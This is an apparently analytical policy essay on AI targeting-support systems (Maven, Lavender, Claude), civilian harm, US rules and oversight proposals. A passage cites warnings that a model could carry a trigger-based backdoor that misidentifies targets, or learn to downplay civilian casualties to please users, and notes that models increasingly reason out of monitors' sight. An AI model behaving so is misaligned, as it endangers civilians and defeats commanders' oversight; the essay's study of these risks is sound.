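The main error was a record that was years out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Officials later reviewed the building several times without correcting its listing. The site may also have received little attention because, as The New York Times notes,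 the Defense Intelligence Agency had long treated Iran's navy as a lower priority than its missiles.

Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people and said that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Some had also expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than these findings, which also cite the outdated intelligence and the staff cuts.

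Three of CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as reassurance, as Moshe Dayan did with Israel's listening devices in 1973. If CNN's are right, the software's alerts were sound and people overrode them. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while the staff relied on another. The remedies would differ, since a better alert is of little use to people who have no time to act on it.

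It is not publicly known whether Claude handled any information about the school, or whether CENTCOM carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Planners might well have chosen the site without Maven's recommendation, because the database already listed it as a military facility and the president had made Iran's navy a priority. In that case, Maven contributed mainly by allowing a faster pace and increasing confidence. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and ProPublica reports that the administration had dismantled much of their work and lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force.

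Software could also have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search might have been enough, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. If a program compared 1,000 targets with recent images and public maps and flagged 5% as doubtful, people would have 50 to examine, which would take 25 hours at 30 minutes each. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data, but after the strike it added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

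### Somalia before and after Maven

One badly chosen target cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) investigated this question by studying Somalia, where American forces received Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. He compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using data from Airwars, a group that collects local reports of civilian harm. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

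| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflects more deaths per strike, which is weaker evidence of a change. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be chance, because with so few strikes, a gap that size would appear about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

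Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that attacks became three times as frequent from April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Those eight months fall in Shabibi's "before" period. If strikes had tripled in April and Maven had changed nothing, the "after" period would have had 1.8 times as many strikes as the "before" period, or about 115, but Airwars counted 153. Maven may explain some of the difference, but so may the administration's decision to let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and its greater use of contractors.

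The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' older page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 for the better-supported reports, while American forces have confirmed five. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so they probably include weaker reports. Hiiraan Online warns that readers who ignore such differences can draw mistaken conclusions about strike trends from Airwars' data.

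Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. But the comparison doesn't rule out that deaths would have risen further under the looser rules without Maven. To separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not.

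One case in Syria shows the software's influence more clearly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and a human decided to treat it as hostile, but that decision might never have arisen without the detection.

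### Twenty seconds in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings in Gaza as targets and another called Lavender to identify people. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers were cited by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call as saying that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

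One person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list should not have been there, and a reviewer who checked only their sex would have missed nearly all the men among them.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers disagree partly about what counts as identifying a person. If software scores people and an officer approves those with high scores, together they can produce a target list, even if the army calls the software a database. But the army's description of the analysts' work also contradicts the officers' account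 of 20-second checks, and outsiders cannot settle that part because the officers spoke anonymously.

Later reporting emphasized commanders' orders more. In December 2024 The New York Times described an order, issued within hours of the Hamas attack, that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians, and limits of ten or more were rare. Abraham's sources had also said that superiors demanded more targets, and that the number of people Lavender marked depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a militant. Whoever sets such a threshold decides how many false targets to accept before any reviewer sees a name.

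On this evidence, commanders set the pace, but they could not have sustained it for long without more people and buildings to target. The New York Times reported that the army used up much of its vetted pre-war list within days and then turned to AI to find more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said before the war that Israel once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

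### Single targets and the war as a whole

Software can help select a building to strike without influencing whether a country goes to war. Even Trump's intelligence agencies may have had little influence on his decision to attack Iran, and no public report describes Maven or Claude advising him on whether to start, widen or stop the war. The software's speed also did not determine the campaign's length or pace. Had the opening rate continued for all 38 days, there would have been about 38,000 strikes, nearly three times the actual number.

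A target list can still affect the larger choice indirectly. Running out of targets gives a military's leaders an occasion to ask whether more bombing would achieve anything, and a system that keeps finding targets removes that occasion. In Gaza, such a system may have helped the bombing continue at a pace that the old list could not have supported, though Israel's leaders also had strong reasons to go on. Maven's screens also present a choice between ways of striking, letting an officer compare aircraft by fuel and distance. Someone else decides whether to pause and negotiate, and that person may see only the totals. A president can learn from a total of 13,000 strikes how active his forces have been, but not whether Iran is closer to accepting terms.

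Striking a single target can affect the whole war. Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who could have ordered his forces to stop fighting. No public evidence shows that AI selected him, but a program that ranked leaders by military importance might not account for the need for someone to agree to a ceasefire.

People who described Palantir's ambitions to Albergotti said the company expects language models to take on more of the planning, including suggesting strategies. A model that recommended strategies would be advising on how to fight the war, and a bias towards escalation in that advice could do more damage than a wrong building on a target list.

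## Rules and procedures for keeping control of the decision

The American military has detailed rules for weapons that choose their own targets, but few for software that suggests targets to an officer. Its main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised in January 2023.

### Why advice falls outside the directive

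The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

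The directive excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion covers Maven, which fires nothing itself, and a chatbot that drafts a briefing. It is harder to say whether the exclusion applies when Maven sends a target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as in the example Palantir's representatives gave.

Whether the directive covers targeting software can depend on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks selected targets by priority. If that software is part of a missile system, the Pentagon must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must find its display easy to understand. The directive requires neither when the software runs in a headquarters that passes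 a list of targets to the missile's crew. Even if the directive were extended to headquarters software, the three senior officials would not have to approve it, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need their approval.

Officers who use advisory software still have to obey the law of war. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all its AI, which make personnel responsible for how they use it and call for methods and data that others can audit. But these principles are general and don't prescribe a test that a target list must pass before a headquarters relies on it.

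The wording of allied standards has a similar gap, since it doesn't specify what information the person in control must have. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The same gap exists in the phrase "meaningful human control", which 42 states called for in a September 2025 joint statement on autonomous weapons.

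### New American rules in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a model does what its users intend. The strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

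Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven main projects, uses AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to support decisions ranging from campaign planning to individual strikes. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise that the agents will turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. Even if officials keep both promises, the agents could still determine which options a commander sees.

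Thirty days is little time to test an AI adviser, and related models can give different advice, as Fitoussi found with Claude. The strategy also ties future funding mainly to how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions. But use rises whether officers rely on a system sensibly or too much.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not require the Pentagon to bring advisory software under the directive. Other parts may matter more for AI advisers. The memorandum orders a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and a training curriculum and standard testing methods within 120.

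A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to offset any reduction in testing or in commanders' ability to use their own judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tighter definitions, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

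Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, covers advisory software. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a common framework for testing AI models by June 2027 and to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028, which is 22 months after the war with Iran began. A major system is one that supports military operations, planning or other departmental work. It must also affect an important information system and have at least 500 users a year.

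Maven almost certainly qualifies. An AI adviser that serves only the Joint Chiefs and their closest staff might have too few users to qualify, even though its advice could help start a war. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many mistakes a system might cause, but a poor guide to the damage one mistake could do. Lawfare reports that the same act requires risk-based testing standards for the intelligence agencies' AI systems and continued tracking of how well those systems work.

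A stricter pending bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. It assigns some of the checking to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its own version by mid-October, but the Senate's had only cleared the committee.

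Records of this kind could show investigators why a school was on a target list. They would be less useful for finding a warning that the software never passed on, unless they also included the material it rejected.

### Informing a nuclear decision

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to advice on those decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only that people should control the decision to use the weapons. The Senate committee's draft is similarly narrow. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

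Trump's June memorandum also revoked Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove people from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision. The revocation removes an order that American agencies had to follow, though it does not cancel the joint promise of 2022. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but its classified annex may.

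Even the broader promise is easy to meet. Strategic Air Command's duty officer would have met it in June 1980, though his instructions left him nothing to decide. An official who only forwards a machine's summary to the president would also meet it.

### Who sets an adviser's limits?

In February and March 2026, the Pentagon tried to force new contract terms on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions coercive and unprecedented.

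The January strategy had ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. The June memorandum went further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

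The government has a good argument on control, because a supplier that can switch off a system during a crisis has real authority over the operation, and voters cannot remove that supplier. A supplier can also change the advice unintentionally by updating the model. Requiring approval for updates would let commanders keep the version they have tested, though this conflicts with the strategy's goal of fielding new models within 30 days.

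One argument for letting companies set limits is that they usually know the most about how their models fail. Another is that an "any lawful use" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and the law barely regulates advice, so a model can persistently recommend escalation without breaking any law.

Neither of the disputed safeguards would have prevented Claude's use in Maven, where an officer approves each target. American officers were using it to plan strikes on Iran during the dispute. The outcome of the dispute therefore matters less for AI advisers than for autonomous weapons, though it does affect who may change the model.

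A contract's permitted uses are only one kind of limit. Without changing the contract, the Pentagon or a contractor could add or delete instructions like those that reduced escalation in Elbaum and Panter's wargame. Congress could also set limits. It has already barred the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

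### Proposals for advisory software

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes extending Directive 3000.09 to this software. It also recommends procurement standards, training for everyone who uses or maintains these systems, and more research on their reliability. Some of the failures it warns of would be hard for an officer to notice. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misidentifies targets when a particular signal appears. Even without tampering, a model might learn to prioritize targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or to play down civilian casualties because its users want to go ahead. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but the memo does not report any in combat.

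The proposed rules would make one named person accountable for each attack in which AI had suggested the target, and would require people to review every such target carefully at each stage. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour at each of three stages would take 1,500 hours, or 125 twelve-hour shifts. To comply, a military would have to hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets. Naming one person gives that person a reason to insist on enough time for review. But it could also create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human, such as an officer with 43 seconds per target, takes the blame for a failure he could do little to prevent.

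Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the written steps a weaker guide to what they do. A log of the documents a system opened and the ones it passed on would be safer evidence, because it does not depend on the model's description of its own reasoning.

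Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain why rules for autonomous weapons don't suit advisory systems. Their report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides targeting into phases of setting goals, choosing targets and means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. An autonomous weapon operates only while the mission is being carried out, but an advisory system can influence several phases. A rule that requires human judgement when a weapon fires may therefore apply only after the advice has had most of its effect.

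An advisory system's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it, so that person has a chance to catch it, whereas an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill someone at once. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person may end up passively approving the system's advice. They say governments could add advisory systems to existing international talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or create no special process, and they think the evidence could justify any of these. Their subject is targeting, so talks with the same scope would not cover a model that advises a president on whether to go to war.

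### Hearing rival advisers together

A leader can change how advice reaches her without waiting for new rules. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that advisers who disagree should argue in front of the president instead of settling their differences beforehand. This works only if the advisers have roughly equal information, staff, standing and skill in argument. The president must also follow the debate, and there must be time for it. George wanted the national security adviser to make sure each option got a fair hearing, without promoting one of his own.

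Kennedy's advisers met most of these conditions in October 1962. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the officials who planned it also argued for it, and the CIA's own estimators did not know about it. The contrast supports George's argument, but two decisions by one president are weak evidence, and the difference may partly reflect that Kennedy had learned by 1962 to distrust confident planners. Schub's study gives a broader reason to hear the State Department and the Pentagon together, because they tended to give presidents different kinds of information.

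AI could make debate between departments fairer by giving a small department analytical help that only the Pentagon can afford today. It could also make the debate pointless, because if five departments ask the same model the same question and it searches the same database, the president may hear the same view from all five.

Debate takes time, though. Kennedy had a week, but Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes.

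### Israel's devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the accepted view whether or not he believes the objection. Israeli military intelligence created a unit for this after 1973, when its chief's mistaken estimate had kept the government from mobilising. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the agency's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers wrote papers challenging the analysts' conclusions and sent them directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. They therefore did not have to get past a superior like the one who called Zusia Keniezer an alarmist in 1973.

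On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Officials had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a war. Israeli journalists have since reported that the head of the devil's advocate unit, which was meant to prevent this kind of surprise, circulated warnings in the weeks before the attack. The unit did not prevent the surprise, either because its warnings persuaded no one or, if the reports are wrong, because it also missed the danger.

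Sincere dissent also failed before Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. The New York Times later reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Israel already had the plan and someone who understood it, so more or better objections would probably not have been enough.

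Experiments offer some support for organised disagreement. David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups of business students made better recommendations when they used a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people who actually disagreed stimulated better thinking than people playing devil's advocate.

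A permanent critic is also easy to discount, because the critic objects to sound estimates almost as often as to wrong ones. Suppose one estimate in ten is wrong, and the critic objects to 95% of wrong estimates and 90% of sound ones. An objection should then raise a leader's doubt about an estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. An objection from an analyst who objects to 40% of wrong estimates and only 5% of sound ones should raise it to 47%. The permanent critic can still help by finding a fact that others can check.

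A chatbot asked to attack a plan has the same weakness, because it can produce an objection to almost anything. It would be more useful to ask the chatbot what evidence would prove the plan wrong, and then send someone to look for it.

### Standard words for probability

In 1951, Sherman Kent's CIA board wrote in an intelligence estimate that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the board's members what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so readers could not have known how likely the board thought an attack was.

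American intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets a range for each term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

If General Gray's later account of the Bay of Pigs is right, standard probability terms would have changed the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" to "unlikely" before it reached Kennedy. In October 1973, Zeira's "lower than low" might have become "almost no chance". Elazar, who said war was less likely than no war, would have needed a more precise term, and someone might then have noticed that the two men disagreed.

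Readers may still interpret the terms differently. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the UN climate panel's similar scale in 24 countries. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and understood them better when the numerical range appeared beside each word. An AI adviser could include the range whenever it uses one of these terms.

The ranges also discard information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues analysed more than 888,000 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into broad categories like these made them less accurate (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). A leader who must strike if the chance of attack exceeds 33% cannot decide based on "unlikely", because it covers both 25% and 40%. She needs the number and a record of how often the adviser's earlier numbers proved right. Different wording would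 not have corrected Zeira's estimate itself.

### A second channel

Officers rejected the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 because satellite and radar data also reached them by a route that bypassed NORAD's computers. Leaders who use an AI adviser might get a similar check from an analyst who reads the original reports, or from an embassy that can telephone the president's staff directly. This second channel needs independent sources as well as a separate route. When an informant called Curveball described Iraqi laboratories, three others seemed to confirm his story, but almost all the reports came from him.

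Suppose an adviser gives a false warning in 10% of cases where there is no threat. If a second channel has the same error rate, and its errors are unrelated to the adviser's, both will give a false warning in 1% of those cases. If the second channel is also wrong in half the cases where the adviser is wrong, that figure rises to 5%.

Two language models may not be very independent of each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found on one set of test questions that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions were general and did not involve intelligence reports, but the finding is a reason to use people or raw sensor data for the second check.

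Extra channels can also make people less careful. Scott Sagan argues that when several people share responsibility for safety, each may leave the problem to someone else, as the captain of the *Sides* left it to the *Vincennes*. The people running a second channel need explicit instructions to speak up when they disagree.

### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

An official can write down her own judgement before reading the AI's recommendation. She can then compare the two, and her staff can see afterwards how often the recommendations changed her mind.

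In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this procedure and two others that make people think before accepting advice. As a group, the procedures reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the procedures that worked best, so a busy headquarters might soon abandon them.

Having people record a provisional answer before they see the AI's can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer overall.

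The cadets at West Point also answered before they saw any advice, and they still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. These results show how trained people perform with this safeguard, so officers who see the machine's answer first may do worse.

A president usually cannot form an independent judgement, because all her information comes from the briefing. But before reading the recommendation, she could write down what evidence would justify a strike. That would make it harder for an adviser to change her standard for a strike along with her beliefs.

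### An audit of wording

An official can test an AI adviser before a crisis by giving it pairs of briefings that contain the same facts in different words. One version might report a 30% chance of attack and the other a 70% chance of no attack. The official has to check that the facts match. "Probably deploying" and "possibly deploying" would not be a valid pair, because they express different probabilities, which a good adviser should treat differently.

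Suppose the auditor runs 200 pairs and the recommendation changes in 30 of them, or 15%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 10% and 20%. Testing 800 pairs would halve the margin. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so the auditor would learn much less from 200 rewordings of the same border crisis than from 200 different crises.

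Some of those changes may have nothing to do with wording. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. The auditor also needs to run 200 pairs of identical briefings. If the advice changes in ten of those pairs (5%), wording accounts for a difference of about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. If it changes in 30 of the identical pairs as well, the auditor has found that the adviser is unreliable but has no evidence that wording matters.

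The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose one version in each pair uses more alarming language. If that version produces the more forceful recommendation in 27 of the 30 changes, anyone who chooses the wording can push the adviser towards force. If the changes divide evenly, nobody can steer the advice reliably, but a leader should not rely heavily on a single answer. The auditor should also separately count the pairs in which the advice moved from waiting to striking, since those changes could start a war.

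The Pentagon could add this test to the framework it must write under section 1533. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model or someone edited the instructions. The same official could give the pairs to human briefers to learn whether the software is easier to sway than the people it assists.

### Finding what the adviser left out

The wording audit cannot detect filtering. An auditor who reads only the reports an adviser forwarded may find them all accurate, as with the four out of ten in the earlier example. The auditor needs the other six to see that the four are misleading. The system therefore has to keep everything it searched, along with a record of what it passed on and when.

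Nobody could read everything a system leaves out of a briefing, but an auditor can check a sample. Suppose a system searched 5,000 items and used 50. The auditor draws 300 at random from the remaining 4,950 and gives them to analysts who have not seen the recommendation. If the analysts decide that three should have reached the leader, the system probably left out about 50 important items, as many as it used. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 10 to 140. Even the low figure would justify a closer look, since one report of damaged boats under tow might have changed the American response in the Gulf of Tonkin.

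Analysts should make these judgements without knowing how the crisis ended, because ignored warnings look important after an attack and trivial after a quiet week. The auditor should also be independent of the office that runs the system. The National Security Agency wrote its own chronology of the Gulf of Tonkin, and Hanyok could correct it decades later only because the agency had kept most of the reports that the chronology left out.

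Such an archive would be a valuable target for spies, and intelligence agencies would resist giving auditors access to their sources. Inspectors with security clearances could work inside the agencies, as they do for other secret programmes, but they could examine only what the agencies had collected. In September 1962, for example, American officials stopped U-2 flights directly over Cuba, so an archive would have lacked any photographs those flights might have taken.
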